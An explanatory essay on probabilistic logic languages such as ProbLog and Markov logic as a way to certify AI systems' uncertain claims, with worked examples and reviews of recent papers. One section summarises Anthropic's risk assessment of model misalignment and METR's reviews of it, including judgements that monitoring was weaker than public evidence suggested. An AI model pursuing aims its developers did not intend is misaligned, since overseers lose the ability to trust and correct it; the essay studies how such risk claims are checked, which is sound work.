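# Probabilistic logic as a way to certify uncertain claims made by AI systems

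## What it would take to check a probability

Probabilistic logic is a family of formal languages for reasoning about uncertain matters. It joins logic, which determines what follows from what (if the pump has failed, the tank will overflow), with probability theory, which determines how probabilities combine. An author writes down the basic statements that may or may not be true, assigns a number to each, and adds the rules that connect them. A program then computes how likely any other statement is. John von Neumann used the phrase in lectures at Caltech in 1952, and in 1986 Nils Nilsson described a logic in which the truth value of a sentence is a probability. Two of the best-known languages today are ProbLog and Markov logic networks.

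AI systems give probabilistic logic a new use. A chatbot will readily answer that something is "78% likely" without providing anything that another person could inspect. If the system also had to supply a written model and evidence that the number follows from it, a third party could verify part of the answer without trusting the system, though how large a part is an open question.

### Certificates

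Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. A sceptic could divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would find a divisor at the twenty-third prime, 83. If the claim comes with the factors 83 and 97, the sceptic can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in work grows quickly as numbers get larger. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method can factor their 600-digit product on existing machines in any practical time.

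The note is a certificate, which is data supplied with an answer that lets someone else verify the answer without trusting whoever produced it. The producer is the person or system that makes the claim and supplies the certificate. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects the certificate, ideally a small one that has been proved correct. The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted certificate to mean what it is supposed to mean. In the example, that includes the multiplication routine, the hardware, and the fact that 8,051 is the number in dispute. It does not include the producer, so it doesn't matter how the factors were found. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" use the same arrangement, in which a powerful untrusted system searches for proofs and a simple trusted program checks them.

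A SAT solver takes a logical formula over statements that can each be true or false, and looks for an assignment of those values that makes the whole formula true. If it finds one, the assignment is the certificate, because anyone can substitute the values and check the result. If none exists, the solver's answer is a claim about every possible assignment, and a formula with 300 basic statements has more than 10<sup>90</sup> of them. The solver therefore writes out a proof. For example, a formula might require all four of these conditions: A or B; A or not B; not A or B; not A or not B. The first two together force A to be true and the last two force A to be false, and this contradiction rules out all four assignments at once. A real proof can have millions of such steps, but each is simple enough for a short program to check. Checking is fast relative to the length of the proof, but it can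 still take too long, because for some formulas every proof of this kind is astronomically long.

### Why "78% likely" is different

Both of those claims are either true or false. Suppose instead that a factory manager asks an AI system whether a spare part will arrive by Friday, and the system replies "78% likely". If the part doesn't arrive by then, the claim may still have been reasonable, since it left a 22% chance of that. If the part does arrive, that would also have been consistent with a claim of 95% or 60%.

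The other difficulty is that the number depends on a model that nobody has stated. Perhaps the factory ordered the part from two suppliers, the first of which delivers on time in 60% of cases and the second in 45%. A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to every basic statement, so there are four:

| First supplier on time | Second supplier on time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
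| yes | yes | 0.27 |
| yes | no | 0.33 |
| no | yes | 0.18 |
| no | no | 0.22 |

The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. The part arrives in the first three worlds, so the probability that it arrives is 0.27 + 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.78.

The table also assumes independence. Two statements are independent when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and multiplying 0.60 by 0.45 to get 0.27 is valid only in that case. Suppliers who use the same port are not independent. If the second supplier is on time only when the first is, the chance that the part arrives falls to 60%. If the two are almost never both on time, it can reach 100%. The two delivery rates are the same in every case, so a manager who knew only those rates could not tell whether 78% was right.

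Conditional probability is the probability of one statement given that another is true. We compute it by discarding the worlds where that other statement is false. Given that the part has arrived, the chance that the second supplier was on time is 0.45 divided by 0.78, or about 58%.

Probability judgements are coherent when they fit a single probability distribution. A system that gives 78% to the part's arrival and 30% to its non-arrival is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100%. One can check coherence from the stated probabilities alone. A source is calibrated when about a share *p* of the claims it makes with probability *p* come true, so that of a hundred deliveries it rates at 78%, about 78 arrive. A system can be coherent without being calibrated. For example, it could assign 78% to arrival and 22% to non-arrival every week while half the parts turned up late. Checking calibration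 therefore requires a record of outcomes.

### How reviewers check such claims now

People currently check important claims about likelihood by reading the argument and forming a view. A prominent recent example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the AI developer assesses its own models. The report sets out its case on misalignment, where an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in eight numbered claims. The third is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the specific training processes used and an alignment assessment. Their headings use weaker terms, "unlikely" in two cases and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

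Four weaker statements can add up to a stronger one, but how much stronger depends on their independence. As an invented example, suppose the odds start even and each line of evidence is three times as probable if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the four lines are independent given whether the model is misaligned, the odds become 81 to 1 that it is sound, and the probability of misalignment drops to about 1.2%. If all four rest on the same underlying tests, the last three add nothing and the probability stays at 25%. Verbal headings don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth, so the reader has to guess.

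METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. However, they judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. A heading in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarises the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's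 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of that version cannot retrace their judgement.

METR's work on a related question, the risk from AI that automates research and development, shows how much an assessment can depend on the reviewer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that this risk was very low and did not think the argument adequately supported its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most of the evidence behind that second judgement is not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of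 the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even the people who saw the redacted material found that much of it had several plausible readings. Outsiders therefore have to trust both METR's account of the evidence and how METR weighed it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, and wants to remove the second kind of trust. Cotra argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to accept their judgement calls on hard scientific questions. Cotra also doubts that verification is the right place to start, because companies' claims about risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly and more concrete evidence is needed first. This is a serious objection to any scheme of certificates. A written probabilistic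 model would reduce the imprecision by expressing each judgement call as a rule or number that others could dispute. But it would produce no new evidence, and a company that redacts its evidence could also redact the model's inputs.

### Warrants and what they guarantee

Automated fact-checking has the same problem. A fact-checker typically returns a label, true or false, so its confident mistakes look the same as its correct answers. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the missing piece a warrant. A warrant is a record, separate from the verdict, of what was guaranteed and on what grounds, and a second, independent tool must be able to check it. A logical derivation meets this requirement, but an attention map, which shows the words a neural network weighted most, does not.

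The survey covers 121 works published through August 2026. The team searched four literature databases, followed citations until searches found nothing new, and sorted the results by whether each work formalises the claim, the reasoning, the checking system, the environment in which claims spread, or the legal obligation. Only 30 apply a formal or certifiable method directly to fact-checking and related problems. Another 57 offer methods from other fields that might transfer, and 34 supply context such as standards and regulations. The survey does not claim to be complete and reports no measure of how well its coders agreed, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

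Their most useful contribution is to classify the artefacts by what each one guarantees and how it fails. They use "certificate" in a narrower sense than the one defined above, to mean a guarantee that covers a whole set of inputs.

| Artefact | What it guarantees | What must also hold | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or derivation | The conclusion follows from the stated evidence | The formal version is faithful to the human claim | A valid derivation answers a different question |
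| Witness or counterexample | Some case violates the property | A case in the model is also a case in the world | The conflict lies in the encoding, not in the evidence |
| Certificate (narrow sense) | The property holds for every input in a declared set | The set covers what an adversary would really do | The guarantee is sound but covers the wrong set |
| Quantitative bound | A probability lies above or below a stated value | The model matches measured behaviour, and the computation is feasible | The model is uncalibrated, or simulation silently replaces the exact calculation |
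| Runtime verdict | One recorded run obeyed a rule | The system records the relevant events | The record omits the failure |

A certified "78% likely" would belong in two of these rows. It is a derivation whose conclusion is a probability, so it needs both a faithful translation and a model that matches measured behaviour, either of which can fail. A bare "78% likely" fits none of the rows, and Kekatos and colleagues conclude the same about the credibility ratings that platforms give news sources, which come with nothing to replay and no calibration to justify reading the score as a probability.

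The row for probabilities also has few entries. Of the 87 works that the survey counts as yielding an artefact of some kind, 14 yield a quantitative one, and only three of those apply it directly to fact-checking or a related problem. At the level of reasoning, where the survey places Markov logic networks, all four quantitative works come from other fields. By contrast, VeriFin checks definite claims, comparing financial claims with filed accounts and passing them to a logical solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the baseline systems accepted between 6 and 92.

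### The chain from sentence to world

Each guarantee in the survey covers a single component, and Kekatos and colleagues found no framework that combines such guarantees into a statement about a whole published verdict. For a probability, six components form a chain: the sentence, the formal model, the input numbers, the computation, the certificate and the comparison with the world.

The chain starts with a sentence in ordinary language, such as "the part will probably arrive by Friday", and someone has to decide what counts as arriving and at what hour Friday ends. A formal model then represents the sentence as basic statements and rules. In this example, the model includes two suppliers, a rule that either delivery is enough, and an assumption that the deliveries are independent. A machine can confirm that the model is well formed and free of contradiction, but not that it captures what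 the speaker meant or how deliveries work, and no later check will detect a mistranslation made at this point.

A program can check that the input numbers, 0.60 and 0.45, are valid probabilities and that a longer list of judgements is coherent. If a number comes from delivery records, the program can also recount the records. It can't do this for an elicited probability, which somebody obtained by asking a person or an AI, because there are no records to count.

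The computation and the certificate are the links that a machine can check completely. With two suppliers, anyone can redo the sum by hand. But thirty basic statements give more than a billion possible worlds, and a few hundred give more than any computer could list. The check then has to rely on a certificate instead of recomputation. This certificate must show more than the solver's proof described earlier, because it has to establish that the producer left out no world and counted none twice.

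The last step is to compare the stated probabilities with actual outcomes. A program can do this if people log the claims before the event and agree afterwards on what happened. The comparison tests the source over many claims, but it cannot show whether 78% was the right number for one part on one Friday.

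## Languages that combine logic and probability

A formal model needs a language with a syntax and a semantics. The syntax determines how an author writes down facts, rules and numbers, and the semantics determines which probability distribution the text stands for. The semantics matters more for certificates because the same rules and numbers can stand for different distributions in different languages. Two systems can therefore give different answers without either being wrong.

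### ProbLog and the distribution semantics

Suppose an AI system makes a claim on the strength of two news reports, and both reports rely on the same agency feed. The feed is accurate with probability 0.8. The first report reproduces it faithfully with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7. In ProbLog, an extension of the logic programming language Prolog, this takes five lines:

```
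0.8::feed.
0.9::r1.
0.7::r2.
claim :- feed, r1.
claim :- feed, r2.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The first three lines are probabilistic facts, which are basic statements, independent of one another, each with a stated probability. The last two are ordinary rules, under which the claim holds if the feed is accurate and at least one report reproduces it faithfully.

De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen (2007), in *ProbLog*, introduced such a program as a recipe for drawing ordinary logic programs at random. Each uncertain line goes in with its stated probability, independently of the rest. The success probability of a query is the chance that the resulting program proves it. The idea goes back to Taisuke Sato's distribution semantics of 1995, which ProbLog shares with PRISM, ICL and other languages that *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) lists. As *The Magic of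 Logical Inference in Probabilistic Programming* (2011) explains, chance settles only the basic facts, and the rules then extend each choice of facts to exactly one possible world. With *n* facts there are 2<sup>n</sup> choices, so three facts give eight worlds:

| feed | r1 | r2 | Probability | claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504 | true |
| true | true | false | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.216 | true |
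| true | false | true | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.056 | true |
| true | false | false | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.024 | false |
| false | true | true | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.126 | false |
| false | true | false | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054 | false |
| false | false | true | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.014 | false |
| false | false | false | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006 | false |

The claim is true in the first three worlds, so its probability is 0.504 + 0.216 + 0.056 = 0.776.

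The probabilities of the two proofs can't replace the table, because both proofs depend on the same feed. The proof through the first report has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the proof through the second has 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Their sum is 1.28, which can't be a probability. The usual formula for "at least one of two independent events" gives 1 − 0.28 × 0.44 = 0.877, which is plausible but wrong, because it counts the feed twice, as if each report had its own. The error grows with the number of reports. With ten reports as reliable as the first, the formula gives more than 0.9999, while the true value stays just below 0.8, because the claim can't be more reliable than the feed, however many reports copy it.

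The formula is correct when the proofs have no uncertain fact in common. *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2024) gives an example with two proofs that a person has covid. One uses the person's own test and has probability 0.9, and the other uses an infected contact and has probability 0.36. The proofs depend on different random choices, so the probability of covid is 1 − 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.936.

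ProbLog therefore handles shared sources well if the author knows about them. If the author had written separate facts for two feeds, the program would have returned 0.877 without any error in the calculation. ProbLog also treats two copies of the line `0.8::feed` as independent grounds for the same statement, which raises the probability of the feed to 0.96 and that of the claim to 0.931.

### Independence and the closed world

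The assumption that all facts are independent may seem to rule out most real situations. However, the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Logic Programming Languages* shows that independent facts can reproduce any dependence between true-or-false statements that a Bayesian network can represent. The trick is to put the dependence into the rules. Take the factory's two suppliers, in the case where the second is on time only when the first is:

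```
0.60::first.
0.75::follows.
second :- first, follows.
```

This keeps the second supplier's rate at 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 while making its delivery depend on the first. But if an author doesn't think about dependence, the program treats events as independent by default, and a reader can't tell from the program whether the author intended that.

Variables make it easier to assume independence by mistake. The line `0.9::honest(X)` gives each individual X an independent 90% chance of being honest. With a hundred reporters, the probability that all of them are honest is about 0.003%. A program meant to express 90% confidence in the whole newsroom needs a single probabilistic fact that applies to everyone.

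ProbLog also inherits the closed-world assumption from Prolog, under which a statement is false if no rule proves it. *Inference in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted CNF's* (2012) calls this a crucial difference from first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". In the news example, the closed-world assumption makes the claim false whenever the feed is wrong or both reports garble it, even though the event might still have happened. In first-order logic, the same two rules would imply only that the claim's probability is between 0.776 and 1. A programmer who wants to allow for other ways the claim could be true has to add them to the program. For example, adding an independent one with probability 0.3 raises the claim's probability from 0.776 to 0.843.

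The model also has to include how the evidence came about. The textbook chapter illustrates this with an old puzzle in which two of three prisoners will be executed, and prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. A's chance of survival stays at 1/3 after the jailer answers. The program in the chapter gets this result because it includes a rule for the jailer, who picks at random when both of the others will die and otherwise has only one name to give. A naive calculation that only removes the named prisoner gives 1/2. Similarly, when an AI system cites two agreeing reports, their agreement counts for less if the system searched only for reports that agreed.

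### Markov logic

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, start from the brittleness of ordinary logic, where a world that violates even one formula is impossible. In Markov logic such a world is only less probable. The author attaches a weight to each formula, and the probability of a world *x* is

P(x) = exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …) / Z

Here wᵢ is the weight of formula *i* and nᵢ(x) is the number of its instances that are true in *x*. A formula about all people has one instance for each person. Z is the sum of the exponential term over all worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A world's probability is proportional to the exponential of the summed weights of its true formula instances.

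The smallest example in the paper has one individual and one formula, "if R then S", with weight *w*. Only the world where R is true and S is false violates the formula. That world has probability 1/(3e<sup>w</sup> + 1), and each of the other three has e<sup>w</sup>/(3e<sup>w</sup> + 1). The probability of S given R is therefore 1/(1 + e<sup>−w</sup>). For a weight of 1.5, which the paper attaches to "smoking causes cancer" in a sample knowledge base, this probability is 82%. As the weight grows, the probability approaches 100% and the formula comes closer to a strict rule.

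The formula also lowers the probability of R from 50% to 38%, because the only world it makes less likely is one in which R is true. If R stands for smoking and S for cancer, linking the two lowers the probability that a person smokes, since a formula in Markov logic has no direction and affects the probability of every statement it mentions. Richardson and Domingos reduce the problem in practice by also giving each basic statement its own weight.

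The same thing happens in the news example. A lone statement with probability *p* has the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 1.39 for the feed, 2.20 for the first report and 0.85 for the second. If the author adds a strict formula under which the claim is true exactly when the feed is accurate and at least one report is faithful, Markov logic gives the claim a probability of 0.776, as ProbLog does. If the author instead copies the two ProbLog rules as strict "if" formulas, the probability of the claim rises to 0.817 and that of the feed falls from 0.8 to 0.673, even though the weights are the same. In every world where neither rule applies, the claim can be either true or false, so each of those worlds becomes two worlds of the same weight and counts twice.

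Weights are also hard to judge. The weight of a formula is the log odds between a world where it is true and one where it is false, other things being equal. When formulas share statements, changing whether one formula is true usually changes whether others are, so weights no longer correspond one-to-one with probabilities. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, say that finite weights "lack an intuitive interpretation". Richardson and Domingos suggest specifying how probable each formula should be and letting an algorithm find weights to match. That is sensible, but a third party would then have to check the fitting too.

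Markov logic is most useful when rules conflict. Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers to describe a university department in logical formulas and merged the results into 96 formulas, which contradicted one another. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the formulas would have been useless for inference. Markov logic attaches a weight to each formula, so together they still defined a probability distribution, in which worlds that broke fewer formulas, or formulas with lower weights, were more probable.

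Unknown individuals are harder to handle because the basic definition requires a finite list of named objects. If the number of unnamed objects is uncertain but finite, the author can put a distribution over that number, compute the answer for each case and average the results. The same weights can give different probabilities in domains of different sizes. ProbLog also reasons only about individuals that the program can name, although the series of names may be endless, such as a bird, its offspring, their offspring and so on.

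### Degrees of truth

Probabilistic soft logic resembles Markov logic on the page, but its numbers have a different meaning. A statement can be partly true, with a value anywhere between 0 and 1. This suits vague statements such as "these two products are similar" or "the sensor reading is high". Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, use the rules of Łukasiewicz logic to combine such values:

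- x and y = max(x + y − 1, 0)
- x or y = min(x + y, 1)
- not x = 1 − x

In the news example, "feed and r1" has the value 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, and "feed and r2" has the value 0.5. "One or the other" then has the value min(1.2, 1) = 1, so the claim is treated as completely true. This would make no sense as a probability, since the feed is wrong one time in five. The values also differ from probabilities in that a statement with value 0.5, joined to itself by "and", has the value 0.

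The formulas carry weights, and a world is less probable the further it is from satisfying them. The system looks for the most probable assignment of values, whereas ProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the worlds in which a query is true. Bach and colleagues show how this works with conflicting evidence. One source supports an option to degree 0.9 and another supports a rival option to degree 0.6, but the two values may not add up to more than 1, so the total is 0.5 too high. If the penalty grows with the square of each shortfall, the most probable assignment divides the excess equally and gives 0.65 and 0.35. If the penalty is proportional to the shortfall, every split from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 is equally good, including some that favour the option with the weaker evidence.

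The 0.65 is thus a compromise that depends on the shape of the penalty. Bach and colleagues let the application decide whether to treat it as a degree of belief, a confidence or merely a ranking. In return, the search is a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also a global one, and computers can solve very large cases. This makes probabilistic soft logic useful for ranking and classification, but a certificate for its output would show that an assignment was optimal, not that a claim was 65% likely.

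### Rules with exceptions

Many useful rules have exceptions. For example, a news report is good evidence unless the agency has withdrawn it. ProbLog can express such exceptions with Prolog's "not", which succeeds when the program fails to prove the statement it negates. If the agency withdraws one item in ten, independently of everything else, adding "and not withdrawn" to both rules lowers the probability of the claim from 0.776 to 0.698.

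The distribution semantics requires every choice of facts to lead to exactly one world in which each statement is either true or false, a condition that *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) states explicitly. Two rules that are exceptions to each other violate this condition. The standard counterexample is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Each rule applies unless the other has already been applied, so there are two acceptable worlds and no basis for choosing between them.

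When a set of rules allows two different worlds, answer set programming, a branch of logic programming, accepts both. These worlds are called stable models, meaning that every rule holds in them and the rules account for everything that is true. Probabilistic versions differ in how they divide the probability of a choice among its stable models. Tammet (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search*, ran three such systems on an example in which someone is a Quaker with probability 0.8 and a Republican with probability 0.6. The person is both with probability 0.48 and only a Quaker with probability 0.32.

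| System | What happens to the 0.48 | Probability of being a pacifist |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | It stays undivided | between 0.32 and 0.80 |
| smProbLog | Each stable model gets half | 0.56 |
| plingo | Each stable model gets all of it, and the total is then rescaled to 1 | 0.541 |

All three systems are correct under their own semantics. PASTA's range is the most cautious answer, because nothing in the rules favours either model. The two single figures are easier to use, but each depends on an assumption that is not in the rules.

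### Causes

A Bayesian network, the most familiar way to represent causes, is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, and the probability of a world is the product of the matching table entries. In an example from Rückschloß and Weitkämper, clouds have a probability of 0.5, rain given clouds 0.6 and a wet road given rain 0.9, so all three occur together with probability 0.27. Bayesian networks and programs under the distribution semantics can express the same distributions, but programs are usually shorter when the same rule applies to many individuals.

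The direction of the arrows matters because observing something differs from causing it. In the news example, an observer who learns that the claim holds can infer that the feed was accurate, since both rules require it. An editor who inserts the claim by hand learns nothing about the feed, so the probability that it was accurate stays at 0.8. Rückschloß and Weitkämper model such an intervention by deleting every rule whose conclusion is the claim and adding the claim as a fact.

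This works for ProbLog programs in which no statement depends on its own negation through a chain of rules. For other programs, they found that splitting probability equally among stable models can give wrong results. In their example, Anna hears the doorbell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and each opens the door on hearing it if the other does not. If both hear it, there are two stable models, one for each person opening the door, and an equal split gives Anna an overall probability of 5/12 of opening it. If a rule is added that one of two children eats Anna's only bar of chocolate when she opens the door, there are two stable models in which she opens it and one in which Kilian does. An equal split then raises Anna's probability to 1/2, although who eats the chocolate can't affect who opened the door. They fix this by dividing the probability step by step in causal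 order, which restores 5/12.

Some causal systems contain loops. The textbook chapter describes an infection that can cause pneumonia or angina, each of which can then cause the other. A Bayesian network can't represent this loop directly. CP-logic, a language for causal laws, handles it by letting each law act at most once and following every possible course of events. In this example, it gives pneumonia a probability of 0.43.

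General probabilistic programming languages, such as Stan and Pyro, can draw random values for continuous quantities such as arrival times or temperatures. They suit measurements and simulations better than the logical languages. However, most of them estimate probabilities by sampling, and there may be no finite list of possible worlds whose probabilities can be added up.

### One premise, three answers

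In probability theory, a 50% chance that an animal is a bird implies a 50% chance that it isn't, so stating both adds no information. But the two numbers could instead come from two sources, one supporting the statement and the other opposing it with equal strength. The sources then conflict, and a language needs a rule for how the conflict affects the conclusions.

Tammet's paper shows how much depends on this. It describes GK, a theorem prover that searches for proofs for and against a query and reports how strongly each side has support. The example has three lines:

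```
0.5 :: bird(a)
0.5 :: not bird(a)
0.9 :: flies(x) if bird(x)
```

Under the first convention, the two statements about the bird are separate random choices, and the denial does not interfere with the rule. There are eight worlds, and the animal flies in the two that contain both the supporting statement and the rule. Each has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the answer is 0.45. A plain ProbLog program gives this answer if its author represents "not a bird" as a separate statement. Under the second convention, the author adds a condition that the rule applies only when the denial is absent. The animal then flies in only one of those two worlds, so the answer is 0.225. GK follows a third convention, under which it weighs the support for a premise against the opposition before any rule can use the premise. Here the two cancel, so the rule never applies and the conclusion that the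 animal flies has no usable support.

GK does this by drawing a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each statement. It can use the statement as a premise only if the support reaches the threshold and the opposition does not. If the support is 0.7 and the opposition 0.4, this happens for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7, or 30% of the time. For thresholds up to 0.4, both reach it, and GK records a conflict. Above 0.7, neither does, and GK records ignorance. The full report is therefore 0.3 in favour, 0 against, 0.4 conflict and 0.3 ignorance.

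This separates two situations that a single probability of 50% would not distinguish. A statement that nobody has examined gets 100% ignorance, while one with support and opposition of 0.5 each gets 50% conflict and 50% ignorance. ProbLog can't make this distinction because every probabilistic fact needs one exact number, which an author must choose even when they know nothing. Markov logic defaults to a probability of exactly 50% for a statement that has no weight and shares no formula with other statements. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* proposes extending ProbLog-style programs with belief functions, which can leave part of the probability uncommitted and so produce intervals instead of single values.

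Tammet lists published or obvious alternatives to the threshold rule that give 0.42, 0.5, 0.556, 0.583 and 0.65 for the same inputs of 0.7 and 0.4. Each makes a different assumption about how the two sides depend on each other or about how to handle the conflict. GK's 0.3 is cautious because it is the lowest value consistent with the two inputs, but it can't be shown to be right from the inputs alone.

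The same disagreement appears with uncertain exceptions. Tammet considers a rule of strength 0.9 with an exception that has support of 0.7 and opposition of 0.3. GK subtracts the opposition from the support, which reduces the exception to 0.4, so the rule applies 60% of the time and the conclusion gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A ProbLog translation that ignores the opposition leaves the exception at 0.7, so the conclusion gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

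In the news example, suppose a critic disputes the accuracy of the feed with strength 0.3. If the objection has no effect on the rules, the answer remains 0.776. If the rules apply only when the objection is absent, the answer is 0.776 × 0.7 = 0.543. Under GK's convention, the usable support for the feed falls to 0.5, and the answer is 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485. A manager who acts on anything above 50% would act in the first two cases but not in the third.

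According to Tammet, GK's figures measure the support available from proofs and "are not claimed to be posterior probabilities of truth", meaning the probabilities that statements are true given all the evidence. The inputs may be scores for the reliability of a source, and GK does not check that they are calibrated. An answer such as 0.485 therefore need not be calibrated either.

The same figure of 0.8 attached to a statement has a different meaning in each system:

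| Language or system | What 0.8 on a statement means | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|
| ProbLog | The statement is true with probability 0.8, independently of other facts | Total probability of the worlds where the query is true |
| Markov logic | Worlds where it is true are e<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 2.2, times as probable, other things being equal | Total probability of the worlds where the query is true |
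| Probabilistic soft logic | The statement is true to degree 0.8 | Degree of truth in the most probable assignment |
| PASTA | The statement is true with probability 0.8, independently of other facts | Lowest and highest probability over all ways of dividing it among stable models |
| GK | A source supports the statement with strength 0.8 | Support for, support against, conflict and ignorance |

A certificate therefore has to include the semantics as well as the program and the query. "Under the distribution semantics, this program gives the claim a probability of 0.776" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false.

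## Turning an AI's answer into a formal model

An AI system's answer, such as "78% likely", must be translated into a program before a checker can verify it. The translation takes four steps: choosing the basic statements, writing the rules that connect them, supplying the numbers and posing the query. Language models can now carry out all four, and there is some evidence about how well they do it.

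### Four steps in a search system

*OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that answers requests such as "museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". Ordinary search engines handle these requests badly because they rank pages by similarity to the request, which doesn't capture the logic of "or" and "not". In OrLog, a search engine first picks 20 candidates from Wikipedia. A language model then splits the request into basic statements about a candidate and writes the rule that combines them. In this example, the rule is that the candidate is a museum, is in Paris or Amsterdam, and is not an art museum.

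The numbers also come from a language model. The system prompts the model with a statement and a true-or-false question, then reads the scores *t* and *f* that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word. The plausibility of the statement is e<sup>t</sup>/(e<sup>t</sup> + e<sup>f</sup>), so if "True" scores 2 higher than "False", the plausibility is 0.88. ProbLog treats the plausibilities as independent probabilistic facts and computes the probability that the candidate satisfies the whole request. The system ranks the candidates by this probability.

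In an invented example, a candidate gets 0.95 for being a museum, 0.90 for being in Paris, 0.05 for being in Amsterdam and 0.20 for being an art museum. If these are treated as independent, the probability that it is a museum in Paris or Amsterdam but not an art museum is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.95) × 0.80 = 0.688. But no museum is in both cities, and every art museum is a museum. A program that included these two facts would give (0.95 − 0.20) × (0.90 + 0.05) = 0.713. The request mentions neither fact, so a translator that works only from the request will leave them out. A certificate for 0.688 would then certify a model that contains a mistake, although the difference is small and would rarely change a ranking.

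Hoveyda and colleagues tested OrLog on 1,727 requests whose correct answers come from Wikipedia categories. When the language model could read Wikipedia descriptions of the candidates, OrLog's top-ranked candidate was correct for 30.8% of requests, compared with 26.3% when the same model judged each candidate directly and 18.2% for the search engine alone. The search engine found a correct candidate for only 57% of requests, so no re-ranking method could have scored higher. Without the descriptions, the language model had to rely on what it had learned in training, and OrLog's correct logic did not make up for the model's poor estimates. OrLog's score fell to 16.1%, below both direct judgement (19.2%) and the search engine alone.

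The gains were largest for requests with "or". Models that judged candidates directly tended to treat "or" as "and", rejecting candidates that met only one of the two conditions. For requests that used only "and", OrLog had almost no advantage. Writing the decomposition into the language model's prompt didn't help, and with descriptions it lowered the share of correct answers from 26.3% to 24.1%. The benefit therefore seems to come from ProbLog's calculation and not from the decomposition alone. Some of it may come from finer ranking, since the model that judged candidates directly could answer only true or false.

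These results concern rankings, which would stay the same if every final score were halved, so they are not evidence that a candidate with a score of 0.69 has a 69% chance of being right. Hoveyda and colleagues describe the plausibilities as degrees of support, not as probabilities in the strict sense. They note that Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025) had used probabilistic logic programming to outperform language models on uncertain text, but took the probabilities of the basic statements as given.

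### Programs for whole situations

OrLog needs only one formula for each request. Modeling a situation also requires deciding which hidden causes matter and how they produce what people observe. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model do this for 14,912 invented scenarios about sport, healthcare and general topics. In one type of scenario, a player wins consistently but loses one match. The language model wrote each scenario and about four queries about it, identified hidden quantities such as each player's strength, and wrote a Pyro program linking them to the results. Running the programs gave a probability distribution for each of 59,633 queries.

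Zhang and colleagues used these distributions to train two small language models. The training brought the models' answers closer to the programs' answers, even on types of scenario absent from the training data. The researchers treat the programs' answers as the ground truth, although a language model wrote the programs. They checked some of the programs by comparing them with those from an earlier system, the Model Synthesis Architecture, in which a language model translates scenarios written by people. The two sets agreed closely, but language models wrote both, so the comparison would not reveal a misreading common to both. The training also brought the small models' answers closer to human judgements, which is better evidence that the programs are accurate.

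The same problem affects one of their more surprising findings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct answers were further from the programs' answers than those of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even strong models answer such queries poorly. Gemini's answers could also reflect different but reasonable assumptions about the scenarios. Because the scenarios are invented, no real outcomes can show which explanation is right.

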